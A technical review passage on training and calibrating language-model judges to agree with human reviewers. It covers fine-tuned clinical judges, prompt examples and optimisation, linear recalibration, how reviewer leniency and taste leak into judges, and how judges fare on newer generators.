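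The researchers held out cases but not physicians, so the figures in the table don't measure how PrecepTron would perform with new reviewers. The same limit applies to its rescoring of answers from five published studies, which recovered their main findings. Buckley and colleagues say this reproduces each study's standard of evaluation but does not check the clinical judgements behind it. PrecepTron may also have learned leniency from the physicians who supplied its training scores. In one case, the correct diagnosis was a fistula between the oesophagus and the sac around the heart. GPT-5, shown only the first few words of the case, proposed an overactive thyroid with an irregular heartbeat and two other rhythm disorders. PrecepTron gave this answer a 5, which the researchers call a borderline judgement that may reflect the physicians' leniency.

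### A very small judge

PrecepTron needs a graphics processor with 80 gigabytes of memory. Wang and Lee (2026), in *More Human, More Efficient*, used a much smaller model, with 1.7 billion parameters and four-bit quantisation, which stores each weight at very low precision to save memory. They wrote 97 questions about material on the Singapore Prison Service's website and had seven small models answer each one. Expert annotators scored every answer twice on six criteria, including accuracy and conciseness.

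The trained judge reached a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.58, while GPT-5-mini, the best of four prompted GPT models, reached 0.25. This large advantage may be real, but the experiment has two problems.

Before fine-tuning, the model could not produce scores in the required format, so there is no base judge to compare with. The result therefore does not show how much the model learned about judging and how much it learned about the format.

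The more serious problem is that Wang and Lee added altered copies of each example before splitting the data 90–10 into training and test sets. They made the copies by rewording the instructions, reordering the parts of the prompt or masking some words. If each example had just one altered copy and the split was random, about 90% of the test examples would have another version in the training set, with the same answer and scores. A judge could then do well on the test by memorizing the training examples.

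Without the altered copies, the best version of the judge reached 0.44. Wang and Lee credit the difference to better generalisation, but leaked twins would produce the same pattern. The 0.44 is probably the safer figure, and it still beats GPT-5-mini by a good margin. (The abstract gives the lead over the best GPT model as 0.23 and the results section as 0.33. The reported alphas support 0.33.)

### Learning from editors

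Editors' changes provide a different kind of label. Chakrabarty, Laban and Wu (*AI-Slop to AI-Polish?*, 2025) used 1,282 AI-written paragraphs that professional writers had edited, each scored for quality from 1 to 10 before and after editing. They treated each edited version as better than its original and trained several reward models, which are judges whose scores can steer another model's output. The best was a fairly small model that reads text but does not generate it. They tested it on pairs of texts from five sources. The table gives the percentage of pairs on which each judge picked the text that people preferred.

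| Test pairs | Trained model | AI-text detector | GPT-4o | GPT-4o with five examples | o3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human against AI writing | 99.8 | 100.0 | 7.5 | 39.5 | 67.7 |
| Long pieces, human and AI | 80.6 | 72.6 | 56.2 | 68.8 | 85.4 |
| Edited AI paragraphs, as in training | 72.6 | 56.5 | 37.8 | 40.3 | 41.4 |
| Human against human writing | 67.3 | 47.3 | 47.7 | 67.3 | 67.5 |
| Chatbot replies, judged by the public | 51.0 | 48.4 | 55.4 | 55.5 | 59.6 |
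| Average | 74.3 | 65.0 | 40.9 | 54.3 | 64.3 |

The average makes the trained model look better than it is. On the first row, a commercial detector of AI text gets everything right without assessing quality, and GPT-4o is wrong so consistently that reversing its verdicts would make it 92.5% accurate. The third row uses the same kind of material as the training set. On the remaining three rows, the trained model averages 66%, while o3, which had no training on the edits, averages 71%.

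The model learned something from the editors' changes, but much of what it learned may be to penalize AI mannerisms. That could be exactly what is needed for its intended job of cleaning up AI drafts, though it is less useful for choosing between two good human writers.

Chakrabarty and colleagues also tested the model on fresh AI drafts. They generated 20 edited versions of each of 100 drafts, and nine professional writers ranked the original, a random edit and the edit that the model scored highest. The writers agreed with the model's preferences 66% of the time. Agreement rose with the gap between the model's scores, from 55% when the two scores were within half a point to about 80% when they were more than three points apart. No other judge ranked the same drafts, so this test does not show how much the training added.

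### Spending the labels on the prompt

The simplest alternative to fine-tuning is to put some scored examples in the prompt. When Buckley and colleagues gave PrecepTron's base judge five examples, its accuracy improved on some tasks but fell from 76% to 67% on consultation notes. *Aligning Black-box Language Models with Human Judgments* (van den Burg, Suzuki and colleagues, 2025) tested three models on 29 tasks with one example per category. On average, agreement rose about 1% for two models and fell about 1% for the third. *Bridging Human and LLM Judgments* (2025) put up to 80 examples in GPT-4o-mini's prompt and found only a slight improvement.

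Examples sometimes help. GPT-4o gained 13 points on the writing pairs, though further examples added nothing. It is unclear why examples so often fail to help. Van den Burg and colleagues suspect that long prompts make the instructions harder to follow. A handful of examples may also be too few to show how a panel uses its scale, while giving the model plenty of irrelevant detail to copy.

Automatic prompt optimisation searches for better wording instead. Buckley and colleagues used GEPA, a program that proposes new prompts and keeps the one that produces the closest agreement with the physicians on validation cases. Its results were as erratic as those from the examples, and it lowered accuracy on patient management from 72% to 63%. However, the test gave GEPA little to work with. It tried at most 15 prompts, and when there were only two training cases, it used one to develop the prompts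 and the other to choose among them. The winning prompt may therefore have suited only the case used to choose it.

Wang and Lee also got no improvement from MIPROv2, a program that selects instructions and examples together. GPT-4o's alpha fell from 0.20 to 0.01 and GPT-5.2's from 0.21 to 0.05. Drops this large may come from a fault in the optimised prompt, perhaps a misread scale, so they are weak evidence against prompt optimisation in general.

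Patiently revising a prompt by hand can do better. In *Synthetic Persona Pretraining*, Minder, Moskvoretskii and colleagues (2026) needed a judge to accept or reject short comments that a model had written about documents. Six of the researchers reviewed 83 comments, and the team then revised the judge's prompt about 50 times with help from Claude Opus 4.6. The judge's agreement with the reviews, measured by kappa, rose from 0.37 to 0.55. That gain is as large as many from fine-tuning, but kappa could vary by 0.13 between runs of the same prompt. The team also kept adding reviews while revising the prompt, and the researchers call the figures illustrative. Prompts can also overfit, as the DeepSeek judge that did worse on fresh items showed.

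### Correcting the scale

Another option is to leave both the model and the prompt alone and translate the judge's scores. Van den Burg and colleagues did this with a linear map. Write each of the judge's labels as a row of zeros with a single 1 in the position of the chosen category, and stack the rows into a matrix Z. Do the same with the human labels to get Y. The map is the matrix

W = (ZᵀZ + λI)⁻¹ ZᵀY,

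which comes as close as possible to turning Z into Y, with a tiny penalty λ to keep the calculation stable. For a new item, the method multiplies the judge's row by W and picks the category with the largest value.

The algebra hides something very simple. Because each row holds a single 1, the entry of W for judge label a and human label b is

W_ab = n_ab / (n_a + λ),

where n_a counts the items that the judge labelled a, and n_ab counts those among them that people labelled b. With λ near zero, this is just a proportion. Suppose the judge gave a 3 to 40 answers, and physicians gave 25 of those a 4, ten a 3 and five a 5. The map turns every 3 into a 4. The method amounts to a lookup table.

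Here are some of the results for Claude 3 Sonnet, as percentages of exact agreement with people.

| Task | Prompt only | With examples | With linear map |
|---|---|---|---|
| Type of reply to a medical question | 6 | 9 | 80 |
| Fluency of summaries | 5 | 36 | 80 |
| Relevance of summaries | 37 | 26 | 55 |
| Quality of translations | 19 | 15 | 27 |
| Overall quality of solutions to maths problems | 72 | 72 | 73 |
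| Choosing the better of two answers | 85 | 85 | 85 |

The jump from 6% to 80% came mostly from the models learning which labels to use, and very little from better medical judgement. A nurse had labelled many of the replies "not medical", while the models called the same replies "non-serious". One or two labelled examples per category were enough to fix most of the disagreement.

Van den Burg and colleagues report an average improvement of 142% across the three models. The figure for Claude is 117%, but it would be about 14% without the first two rows of the table. If most human labels fall in one category, the map can also raise agreement by predicting that category nearly every time, which discards the information in the judge's output.

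### How much of a gain is recalibration?

The linear map is a useful yardstick because it never sees the item. If the judge gives two answers a 3, one with a dangerous dose and one without, the map must treat them alike. Whatever it adds can only come from how people use the scale and how common each label is. A fine-tuned judge can learn these things too, but it can also learn to tell the two answers apart. The informative comparison is therefore between the fine-tuned judge and the base judge with a map fitted on the same labels:

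total gain = (mapped base − base) + (fine-tuned − mapped base).

The first bracket is recalibration. The second is what fine-tuning adds beyond it, though that may still include the panel's idiosyncrasies.

Recalibration can account for a great deal. Quadratic-weighted kappa can be rewritten as

κ_w = 2rσ₁σ₂ / (σ₁² + σ₂² + (μ₁ − μ₂)²),

where r is the correlation between the judge's scores and the physicians', and the μ's and σ's are the two means and standard deviations. Take a judge whose scores correlate at 0.8 with the physicians', with the same spread of one point, but who is one point too strict. Its kappa is 1.6 / 3 = 0.53. Add a point to every score and kappa becomes 0.80, even though the judge still ranks the answers exactly as before. On the consultation notes PrecepTron went from 0.54 to 0.80. There is no reason to think that strictness explains all of that, but kappa alone cannot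 rule it out.

Accuracy within a tolerance has the same weakness. On diagnostic reasoning, GPT-5 gave an average score of 59% of the maximum, while physicians gave 74%. With a 10% tolerance, that gap alone is enough to make most of GPT-5's scores count as wrong, so its 30% accuracy is weak evidence about whether it can recognise good reasoning. Buckley and colleagues compared fine-tuning with adding examples and improving prompts, but not with recalibrating the judge. They also report no rank correlations, so it is unknown how PrecepTron's gains divide between the two brackets.

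Rank correlation is a good check because it depends only on the order of the scores. A correction that preserves the order cannot raise it, apart from small effects of ties. Rouillard, Mundia and colleagues (2026) show this in *Can LLMs Accurately Score Medical Diagnoses and Clinical Reasoning?*. A jury of three untuned models (Claude Opus 4.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro and o3) scored diagnoses for patients in South African hospitals, and was consistently stricter than the physicians. The researchers fitted an isotonic regression, a stepwise curve that never reverses the order, to 330 diagnoses that physicians had scored. On diagnoses left out of the fitting, the strictness largely disappeared and the typical error shrank, but rank correlation did not change significantly. The linear map can also swap categories, so it could repair a judge whose scores ran in the wrong direction.

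*Human-Residual Steering* (Lyu, Do and Pergola, 2026) describes a method between a lookup table and full fine-tuning. It keeps the judge's weights frozen and trains a small add-on that adjusts the judge's internal activations while it reads an item. The mean rank correlation with people rose from 0.449 to 0.579. Because the add-on responds to the item and not only to the score, it can reorder items, and the rise suggests that it does. The method trains about 88 times fewer parameters than the comparable form of fine-tuning, but its agreement with people is slightly lower.

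### Do strong models still need it?

PrecepTron's own results suggest that fine-tuned judges may not outperform the best untuned models. Averaged over the five tasks, untuned Gemini 3.1 Pro has an accuracy of 79% and a kappa of 0.75, compared with 81% and 0.74 for PrecepTron. On four of the five tasks, the best frontier model matches or beats PrecepTron's kappa. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.6 are older than the versions Feng and colleagues tested.

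The evidence from clinical summaries is stronger. *Automating Evaluation of AI Text Generation in Healthcare* (Croxford, Gao and colleagues, 2025) used seven physicians' scores of summaries of patients' records, with 160 summaries for training and prompting and 40 for testing. It measured agreement by intraclass correlation, in a form that ignores a constant difference in strictness. Fine-tuning raised Llama 3.1 8B, a small model, from 0.33 to 0.56. The much larger Mixtral 8×22B, which had done well before fine-tuning, gained very little. OpenAI's o3-mini, with five examples in its prompt and no fine-tuning, reached 0.82, although examples made GPT-4o worse in the same study, according to the review *Artificial Authority*. Fine-tuning seems to help most when the base judge is weak, but here it fell far short of making up for the difference between models.

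Rouillard and colleagues also compared their jury with other physicians. New panels rescored 30 of the diagnoses, and the untuned jury's rankings agreed with the original panels' rankings more closely than the new panels' did. After recalibration, the jury matched or beat the new panels on every measure. However, the sample was small, and the jury worked from the original panel's own diagnosis and reasoning, so its task was closer to comparing answers with a reference than to diagnosing patients.

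With an answer key, even small models can be good judges. *SLMJURY* (Laddha, Pradhan and Srivastava, 2026) tested 16 untuned models of up to 14 billion parameters on whether answers to maths, science and general questions were correct. The best, Phi-4, was right almost 90% of the time. It did much worse at rating the quality of conversations. There it came ninth, and its scores had a rank correlation of only 0.21 with those of much larger models.

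Without physician scores to check against, nobody could have known which frontier model to trust on each task. On diagnostic reasoning, Gemini agreed with the physicians 68% of the time and Claude 28%, while averaging the three frontier judges gave only 44% agreement. Claude was the harshest of the three on the NEJM cases and the most lenient on the emergency room cases.

A small trained judge is also practical because it runs on a hospital's own computers and does not change when a vendor updates or retires a model. Protecting privacy does not always require a local judge, however. Croxford and colleagues ran OpenAI's models inside their health system's secure cloud.

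Buckley and colleagues recommend collecting 50 to 100 scored answers, testing several judges on them, and fine-tuning only if none agrees well enough. That order makes sense, but it leaves out recalibration. The same scored answers could first be used to fit a linear map that corrects the judge's scores, which might make fine-tuning unnecessary if, for example, the judge is consistently one point too strict.

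## How does a judge pick up the habits of its reviewers?

A fine-tuned judge learns from items and their scores, so it can acquire a reviewer's habit only if something in the items predicts how the habit changes the scores. For example, it can learn a physician's habit of marking down long answers, but it usually can't learn the effect of the physician being tired one afternoon, because nothing in the items distinguishes the ones scored then.

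### The parts of a score

The simple model of a score used earlier had one term for everything except quality and leniency. A finer version splits that term in two:

yᵢⱼ = μ + qᵢ + bⱼ + tᵢⱼ + eᵢⱼ.

As before, yᵢⱼ is reviewer j's score for item i, and bⱼ is that reviewer's leniency, which is the same for every item. The overall mean μ is the average score qualified reviewers would give such items, and the item quality qᵢ is how far item i lies above or below that average. The shared signal is μ + qᵢ. Taste, tᵢⱼ, is reviewer j's particular reaction to item i, such as an extra point for citing a guideline. Noise, eᵢⱼ, is the part of the score that would change if the same reviewer scored the same item on another day.

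A reviewer's leniency and taste count as idiosyncrasy because they are stable, unlike noise. Separating taste from noise requires reviewers to score the same item twice, which they seldom do, so most studies report the two together.

*Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review* (Cortes and Lawrence, 2021) fitted such a model to about 6,000 scores from NeurIPS 2014, a large machine-learning conference. The variance was 1.28 for paper quality, 0.24 for leniency, and 1.27 for taste and noise combined. Taste and noise together therefore affected scores about as much as the quality on which reviewers agreed, and leniency mattered much less.

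Leniency varied more, relative to quality, when *Peer Reviews of Peer Reviews* (2023) applied the same model to people's ratings of reviews. The variance of leniency was about 0.45 times that of quality for most kinds of rater and 0.78 times for authors, compared with 0.19 times for the NeurIPS papers.

Reviewers' leniency can also explain very little of the variation in their verdicts. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) analysed 60,896 yes-or-no verdicts by 186 physicians on whether a chatbot's answer met a given criterion. Differences in leniency explained 2.4% of the variance, and differences between criteria explained 15.8%. The paper attributes the other 81.8% to taste and noise, which must be too high because its model has no term for the quality of each answer. About 22% of pairs of physicians disagreed about the same answer. For yes-or-no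 verdicts, the variance within an answer is half the disagreement rate, so here it is 0.11 out of a total of 0.18. Physicians' differences over the same answer therefore make up roughly 60% of the variance, and nearly all of that is taste or noise.

### What averaging removes

Suppose k reviewers score each item, and their habits are independent. The variance of the average score is

σ_q² + (σ_b² + σ_t² + σ_e²) / k,

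where each σ² is the variance of one part. Averaging leaves quality alone and divides everything else by k. With the NeurIPS figures and three reviewers, leniency falls from 0.24 to 0.08 and taste plus noise from 1.27 to 0.42. Quality then accounts for 72% of the variance, up from 46%.

The calculation changes if the whole panel shares a habit. Write each reviewer's leniency as bⱼ = B + b′ⱼ, where B is common to the panel and b′ⱼ is personal, and likewise write taste as tᵢⱼ = Tᵢ + t′ᵢⱼ. The average becomes

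ȳᵢ = μ + qᵢ + B + Tᵢ + (1/k) Σⱼ (b′ⱼ + t′ᵢⱼ + eᵢⱼ).

Adding reviewers from the same panel shrinks the sum at the end but doesn't change B or Tᵢ. We can't detect these terms from the panel's scores alone, because B is indistinguishable from the overall mean and Tᵢ from the quality of the item. A shared taste also raises inter-rater agreement, so high agreement within a panel doesn't rule it out.

The NeurIPS data offer weak evidence that members of a committee share opinions about a paper that another committee does not. The conference sent 166 papers to two separate committees, whose average scores correlated at 0.55. Cortes and Lawrence compare this with the 0.50 that their model predicts, but that prediction is for single reviewers. For averages of three reviewers, the model predicts 1.28 / (1.28 + 1.27/3) = 0.75. Shared opinions within each committee could explain the shortfall, though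 the model may also be wrong in other ways. Since the organisers split the reviewers at random, any shared opinions more likely came from discussion than from a common background.

A small fixed panel creates a related problem. If the same three physicians score every item, their average scores reflect a constant level of leniency and a single blend of their tastes. A judge can learn both as easily as it can learn one reviewer's habits.

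### Three routes into the judge

With enough data, a judge trained to minimise squared error predicts the average score for items with text x:

f(x) = μ + q(x) + Σⱼ P(j | x) · [bⱼ + tⱼ(x)],

where q(x) is the quality of such an item, tⱼ(x) is reviewer j's taste for it, and P(j | x) is the probability that reviewer j was the one who scored it. Noise is missing because it averages to zero, although a judge with little data can still memorise it. Everything inside the square brackets is idiosyncrasy.

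In the simplest case, the judge learns to add the reviewers' average leniency to every score. This happens when the developer assigns reviewers at random, because every item then has the same chance of going to each reviewer. A lookup table can correct this constant shift, so it does little harm.

A panel's taste enters through the weight that the judge puts on features of the items. Let x_c measure feature c, such as length or the number of sources cited. If the profession as a whole gives that feature a weight of w_c and reviewer j gives it w_jc, then

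tⱼ(x) = Σ_c (w_jc − w_c) · x_c.

A judge trained on this reviewer's scores learns the weights w_jc. Unlike a constant shift, these weights reorder items, which lowers the judge's rank correlation with other reviewers. A reviewer's preferences may also not fit a weighted sum. For example, a physician may fail any answer that contains a dangerous dose, however good the rest is. *Learning What Evaluators Value* (2026) proves that wrongly assuming linear weights can distort both the ranking of items and the apparent importance of each criterion. A language model does not need that assumption, so it can also learn rules like the physician's.

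The remaining route is through how items are assigned to reviewers. If a cardiologist scores the answers about hearts and a dermatologist scores the answers about skin, the subject of an item identifies its reviewer, so P(j | x) in the formula changes with x. A judge can then learn a different leniency for each subject without being told who reviewed each item.

Conferences and journals usually assign reviewers by subject. *Reviewer Scores Are Not Comparable Across Research Areas in ML Peer Review* (Xu, Dai and colleagues, 2026) examined 50,289 papers submitted to ICLR, another machine-learning conference, between 2021 and 2026. Among papers with an average score of about 5 in 2026, the acceptance rates of two topics typically differed by 6 percentage points. The gap between topics at the 90th and 10th percentiles was 15 points. The study also reports an eightfold difference, but that compares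 only the five most and five least successful topics. Research communities may use the scale differently, and area chairs, who oversee decisions, may allow for it. Or the area chairs may know things about the papers that the scores don't reflect. Xu and colleagues can't tell which explanation is right, and they did not train a judge. But if the scales do differ, a judge trained on the raw scores could reduce its training error by learning which topics have generous reviewers.

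### An example with two reviewers

In this example with invented numbers, two physicians give four answers marks out of ten. All four are equally good, with a shared signal of 6. Dr A is a point too generous, adds another point for a long answer and takes one off for a short one. Dr B is a point too strict and ignores length.

| Answer | Dr A's score | Dr B's score | Average | Dr A scores hearts, Dr B scores skin |
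|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heart, long | 8 | 5 | 6.5 | 8 |
| Heart, short | 6 | 5 | 5.5 | 6 |
| Skin, long | 8 | 5 | 6.5 | 5 |
| Skin, short | 6 | 5 | 5.5 | 5 |

A judge trained on Dr A's scores becomes a point too generous and prefers long answers by two points. Training on the average of both physicians' scores removes the leniency, because they happen to err by the same amount in opposite directions. It also halves the preference for length, which only Dr A has. If Dr B had shared that preference equally, averaging would not have reduced it.

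Assigning each reviewer a different subject gives the worst result, because the judge mistakes the reviewers' habits for differences between the subjects. It learns to score answers about the heart two points higher than answers about the skin, and to consider length only in answers about the heart. Adjusting every score by the same amount cannot fix this, since the two subjects need corrections in opposite directions.

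### Experiments with people who wrote the questions

The best-known experiments on such habits are older than language-model judges. In *Are We Modeling the Task or the Annotator?*, Geva, Goldberg and Berant (2019) trained BERT, a small language model, to answer questions that crowd workers had written for three datasets. Two of the datasets, OpenBookQA and CommonsenseQA, contain multiple-choice questions. In the third, MNLI, a worker sees one sentence and writes another that follows from it, contradicts it or does neither.

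They first added each writer's ID to the input. Then, for each dataset, they tested the model on five small groups of writers whose work was not in its training data and compared the results with a random split of the same size.

| Dataset | Accuracy without the writer's identity | With it | Change on new writers, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenBookQA | 52.2% | 56.4% | −12 to −23 |
| CommonsenseQA | 53.6% | 55.3% | −10 to +7 |
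| MNLI | 82.9% | 84.5% | −5 to +3 |

Knowing the writer helped a little on all three datasets, though the gain on CommonsenseQA could be due to chance. The losses on new writers were much larger on OpenBookQA, where all five groups did worse. About half the groups did worse on the other two datasets.

The model could identify writers without the identity numbers. When Geva and colleagues trained it to name a question's writer, its F1 scores for the five most prolific writers in CommonsenseQA were between 0.76 and 0.91. On MNLI, which had far more examples and relied less on a few people, the scores were below 0.5.

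New writers' questions might just have been harder. To check, the researchers took individual writers whom the model had not seen and moved 10 to 30% of each writer's questions into the training set, while keeping its size constant. Accuracy on the two multiple-choice datasets rose by 10 to 20 points, which difficulty alone would not explain, so the problem there was mostly that the model was unfamiliar with the writer. On MNLI, accuracy barely changed, which suggests that difficulty explained most of the differences there.

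Yang, Zhu and colleagues (2020), in *What Gives the Answer Away?*, ran a similar experiment on TVQA, a set of multiple-choice questions about television clips. They gave a language model the questions and the five possible answers without the video. It was right 49% of the time, against 20% for guessing, so the wording alone revealed some of the answers.

The researchers then took the ten most prolific writers. When all ten appeared in both training and testing, accuracy was 50.6%. When they trained on nine writers and tested on the tenth, accuracy fell by 2 to 21 points for nine of the ten and rose by 23 points for the other, an average loss of about 8 points.

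Some of these changes have little to do with unfamiliarity, because the 50.6% is an average over ten people whose questions differ greatly in how easy they are to guess. For four of them, Yang and colleagues also report accuracy after training on the same person's questions, which is a fairer baseline.

| Writer | Trained on the same writer | Trained on the nine others |
|---|---|---|
| w118 | 90.0% | 73.8% |
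| w14 | 64.5% | 48.9% |
| w24 | 31.4% | 30.5% |
| w313 | 24.6% | 30.0% |

The two largest losses in the original comparison were about 20 points each, for w24 and w313. Even a model trained on their questions found them hard to guess, so unfamiliarity probably explains little of these losses. By contrast, w118, the apparent exception, and w14 each show a loss of 16 points on this baseline. This comparison is also imperfect, because the nine writers together supplied more training questions than one writer did.

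In both studies the annotators wrote the items and didn't only score them, so they were generators as well as reviewers. Much of what the models learned was their writing style. A writer's phrasing runs through the whole question and can give away the right answer, whereas a physician who scores a chatbot's reply doesn't change its text. The experiments show that models exploit the habits of a few contributors and that random splits don't reveal this. They don't show how large the effect is for reviewers who only score, and a drop of 23 points would be a poor estimate.

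### When people only give the labels

Labelling existing texts is closer to what reviewers do. In *You Are What You Annotate*, Deng, Zhang and colleagues (2023) gave a model a trainable vector for each annotator and a second vector summarising that person's other labels. The vectors raised BERT's accuracy at predicting individual labels from 47% to 65% on a sentiment dataset with 1,481 annotators, and from 63% to 70% on a dataset about emotions. For annotators who were absent from training, adding the vectors to the text lowered accuracy from 44% to 38% on sentiment and from 63% to 62% on emotions.

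Orlikowski, Pei and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Demographics*, used methods closer to those used to train judges. They fine-tuned Llama 3 8B with LoRA on about 147,000 ratings from about 2,600 people to predict how individual people would rate texts for intimacy, offensiveness, politeness, safety and sentiment. Some versions also received the rater's ID number, or the rater's age, gender, race and education.

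Identity numbers helped a great deal with new texts rated by known raters, and demographic details helped somewhat. With new raters, neither gave a noticeable improvement over the text alone. The demographic gains came mostly from raters whose combination of details was unique in the test data. The model had apparently used the details to identify individual raters, although nobody had told it to, and had learned little about how, say, older people rate politeness. The subject of an item can reveal its reviewer in the same way.

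These tasks depend more on taste than grading a diagnosis does, so their raters may have stronger habits than physicians do. The models also received information about the rater. An ordinary judge doesn't, so if its training items were assigned to reviewers at random, it can learn only the reviewers' average habits.

### Imitating one person's explanations

Written explanations offer more material for copying an individual than scores do. *Human Label Variation as Stable Signal* (Chen, Hong and colleagues, 2026) uses two datasets in which the same four people labelled pairs of sentences and explained each label. In one, they decided whether the second sentence followed from the first, contradicted it or did neither. In the other, they rated how closely the two sentences matched in meaning.

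To test whether the habits were stable, the researchers first trained a classifier to tell which of the four people had written an explanation, after removing much of what came from the sentences themselves. On unseen sentence pairs from the first dataset, it was right 57% of the time from a single explanation, compared with 25% for guessing. When it averaged 50 explanations by the same person, it was right 96% of the time. A judge trains on hundreds of reviews, so it may pick up habits that are hard to detect in any one of them.

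They then tried to imitate each annotator with a small model, Qwen3-4B. They fine-tuned it with a separate set of LoRA matrices for each annotator. Then they trained it to prefer that annotator's explanation to one by another annotator who had given the same label, a step they call cross-annotator preference optimization. These are the results on the first dataset.

| Method | Matches the person's label | Classifier's confidence that the text is by that person |
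|---|---|---|
| Identity number only | 47% | 0.24 |
| 50 examples and a written profile | 55% | 0.49 |
| Fine-tuning | 64% | 0.85 |
| Fine-tuning, then preference training | 63% | 0.87 |

Fine-tuning was clearly the best way to pick up a person's habits, which is partly a drawback for anyone who wants a judge to learn only the signal that reviewers share. Part of the rise in matching labels probably came from learning the task, which any of the four annotators could have taught. The classifier's confidence is more specific to the person, but it depends on style as well as judgement. One annotator wrote longer explanations, and another used more words like "might". A judge that copies these habits in its comments may still give fair scores.

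The study is also small, with four annotators per dataset, and its goal was to imitate individuals. When the researchers trained one shared model on all the annotators' work and gave it the identity numbers, it was much worse at telling the four apart. That is mildly reassuring for judges trained on pooled reviews.

### When the panel's standard is the goal

An institution may want a judge to learn its panel's habits, which we have so far treated as contamination. A rural hospital may want a judge that rewards early referral because the nearest specialist is three hours away, and a journal may care more about replication than novelty. For them, B and Tᵢ are part of the right answer, and a judge that learned only the shared signal would be worse. PrecepTron's developers had this in mind when they proposed swapping one panel's preferences for another's. Buckley and colleagues add that researchers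 could use a judge trained on one panel to study that panel's biases on a scale that would be impractical with people.

This is a good argument, but it supports learning an institution's standard, not the quirks of the three people who supplied the labels. If a hospital prefers early referral, that preference should also appear in the scores of colleagues who didn't label the data. If it doesn't, the judge has learned a labeler's personal preference and the hospital has made it official. Writing the standard into the rubric also helps, because people can then object to it.

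Another objection is that averaging destroys information. Prabhakaran, Mostafazadeh Davani and Díaz (2021), in *On Releasing Annotator-Level Labels and Information in Datasets*, compared individual annotators with the majority label on eight tasks. For recognising disgust, 27 of 82 annotators had a kappa below 0.3 with the majority. For sentiment, about a third of nearly 1,500 did. Some of these annotators may have been careless, and kappa tends to be low for rare labels. But on sentiment, the majority label also agreed less with Black annotators (0.37 on average) than with white ones (0.42), so the loss of information was uneven across groups.

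Disagreement among experts can also indicate a problem with the question. In the HealthBench data, the odds that physicians disagreed were about two and a half times higher when the question lacked context or was ambiguously worded, while real medical uncertainty made no difference. Borgohain and Mariathas suggest that evaluators could reduce disagreement by supplying the missing information, though missing information explains only about 3% of the variance. An average score of 3 doesn't show whether the answer was mediocre or the question needed a follow-up.

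Developers can keep this information by training a model to predict each reviewer's scores separately and combining the predictions afterwards. *LeWiDi-2025 at NLPerspectives* (2025), a competition on learning from disagreement, had two tasks, predicting each annotator's label and predicting the spread of labels for an item. *DeMeVa at LeWiDi-2025* (Ignatev, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes an entry that predicted individual labels using examples in a prompt, then combined them to predict the spread, with competitive results. The models that Orlikowski and colleagues fine-tuned with annotators' identity numbers also came closer to the real spread of ratings on contested texts. A judge of this kind could report that two reviewers would probably pass an answer and one would fail it. Training one requires a dataset that records who gave each score, which is why Prabhakaran and colleagues urge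 developers to publish individual labels.

Cortes and Lawrence also argue that, since any review process makes mistakes, some inconsistency may be healthy because it can keep one type of paper from losing out every time. An unusual paper that one reviewer dislikes may find a sympathetic reviewer at the next conference, but if both conferences use the same judge, the paper faces the same preferences again.

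## Does the learned judgement hold for new questions, newer models and later years?

A judge can overfit to the questions in its training set, or to the models that answered them, even if it doesn't copy any reviewer's habits. This is hard to measure with reviewers' scores, because they mix the effects of the material with those of the reviewers. *On the Shelf Life of Fine-Tuned LLM-Judges* takes its labels from answer keys instead, so if a judge does worse on new material, reviewers' habits can't be the reason.

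### Separating questions from responses

The researchers treat a pairwise judge's input as a draw from two distributions,

X = 𝒬 × ℛ × ℛ,

where 𝒬 is the distribution of questions and ℛ is the distribution of responses, from which both answers come. The two change for different reasons. A new exam changes 𝒬, and a new chatbot changes ℛ.

The questions came from DeepScaleR, a set of 40,000 olympiad-style maths problems, and MMLU-Pro, which has 12,000 multiple-choice questions on subjects from law to psychology. Nine open models answered each question 20 times. They fell into two clear groups, a weak one that got 17 to 26% of its maths answers right and a strong one that got 42 to 50%. The strong models are mostly newer or larger, so moving from the weak group to the strong one simulates the arrival of better generators. Every pair contains one right and one wrong answer from the same generator,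 so a judge can't succeed by learning which model is usually better.

The researchers trained three open models as judges, using 70,000 pairs of maths answers from weak generators or 70,000 from strong ones. GPT-4o judged each pair several times and gave its reasons, and the answer key showed which of its judgements were right. The researchers used these judgements in three training recipes. The first was ordinary supervised fine-tuning on the right judgements. The second was direct preference optimisation (DPO), which also uses the wrong ones. Its loss is

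L = − log σ( β [ log p_θ(y⁺ | x) / p₀(y⁺ | x) − log p_θ(y⁻ | x) / p₀(y⁻ | x) ] ),

where y⁺ is a right judgement, y⁻ is a wrong one, p₀ is the model before training and σ is a function that turns any number into one between 0 and 1. Training makes right judgements more likely relative to wrong ones, and a larger β keeps the judge closer to its starting point. The third recipe added the two losses together.

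A judge got credit for a pair only if it chose the right answer in both orders. Guessing separately for each order would score 25%, and guessing once and keeping that answer for both orders would score 50%.

### Newer generators

The table gives the scores on maths questions that were not in the training set, in percent.

| Judge and recipe | Trained on weak, tested on weak | Trained on weak, tested on strong | Trained on strong, tested on weak | Trained on strong, tested on strong |
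|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, supervised | 46.1 | 41.9 | 44.1 | 42.2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, DPO | 39.4 | 33.9 | 39.6 | 40.9 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, both | 58.5 | 55.3 | 57.6 | 59.3 |
| Ministral 8B, supervised | 45.9 | 41.9 | 42.6 | 43.9 |
| Ministral 8B, DPO | 56.4 | 54.9 | 57.2 | 59.2 |
| Ministral 8B, both | 56.7 | 53.3 | 58.8 | 60.9 |
| Mistral 24B, supervised | 47.5 | 46.6 | 45.9 | 47.7 |
| Mistral 24B, DPO | 68.6 | 65.4 | 66.3 | 69.7 |
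| Mistral 24B, both | 71.4 | 65.2 | 68.5 | 71.1 |

The researchers define three measures from these scores. Write Acc_strong(J_weak) for the accuracy on strong responses of a judge trained on weak ones, and so on. Then

FutureProof = Acc_strong(J_weak) − Acc_weak(J_weak),

RefreshAdvantage = Acc_strong(J_strong) − Acc_strong(J_weak),

BackCompatibility = Acc_weak(J_strong) − Acc_weak(J_weak).

FutureProof is the change in accuracy when an old judge is applied to newer generators. RefreshAdvantage is the accuracy that retraining on the newer generators would add, and BackCompatibility is the change in accuracy that retraining would cause on the older ones. For the Mistral judge in the last row, the values are −6.2, +5.9 and −2.9 points, respectively.

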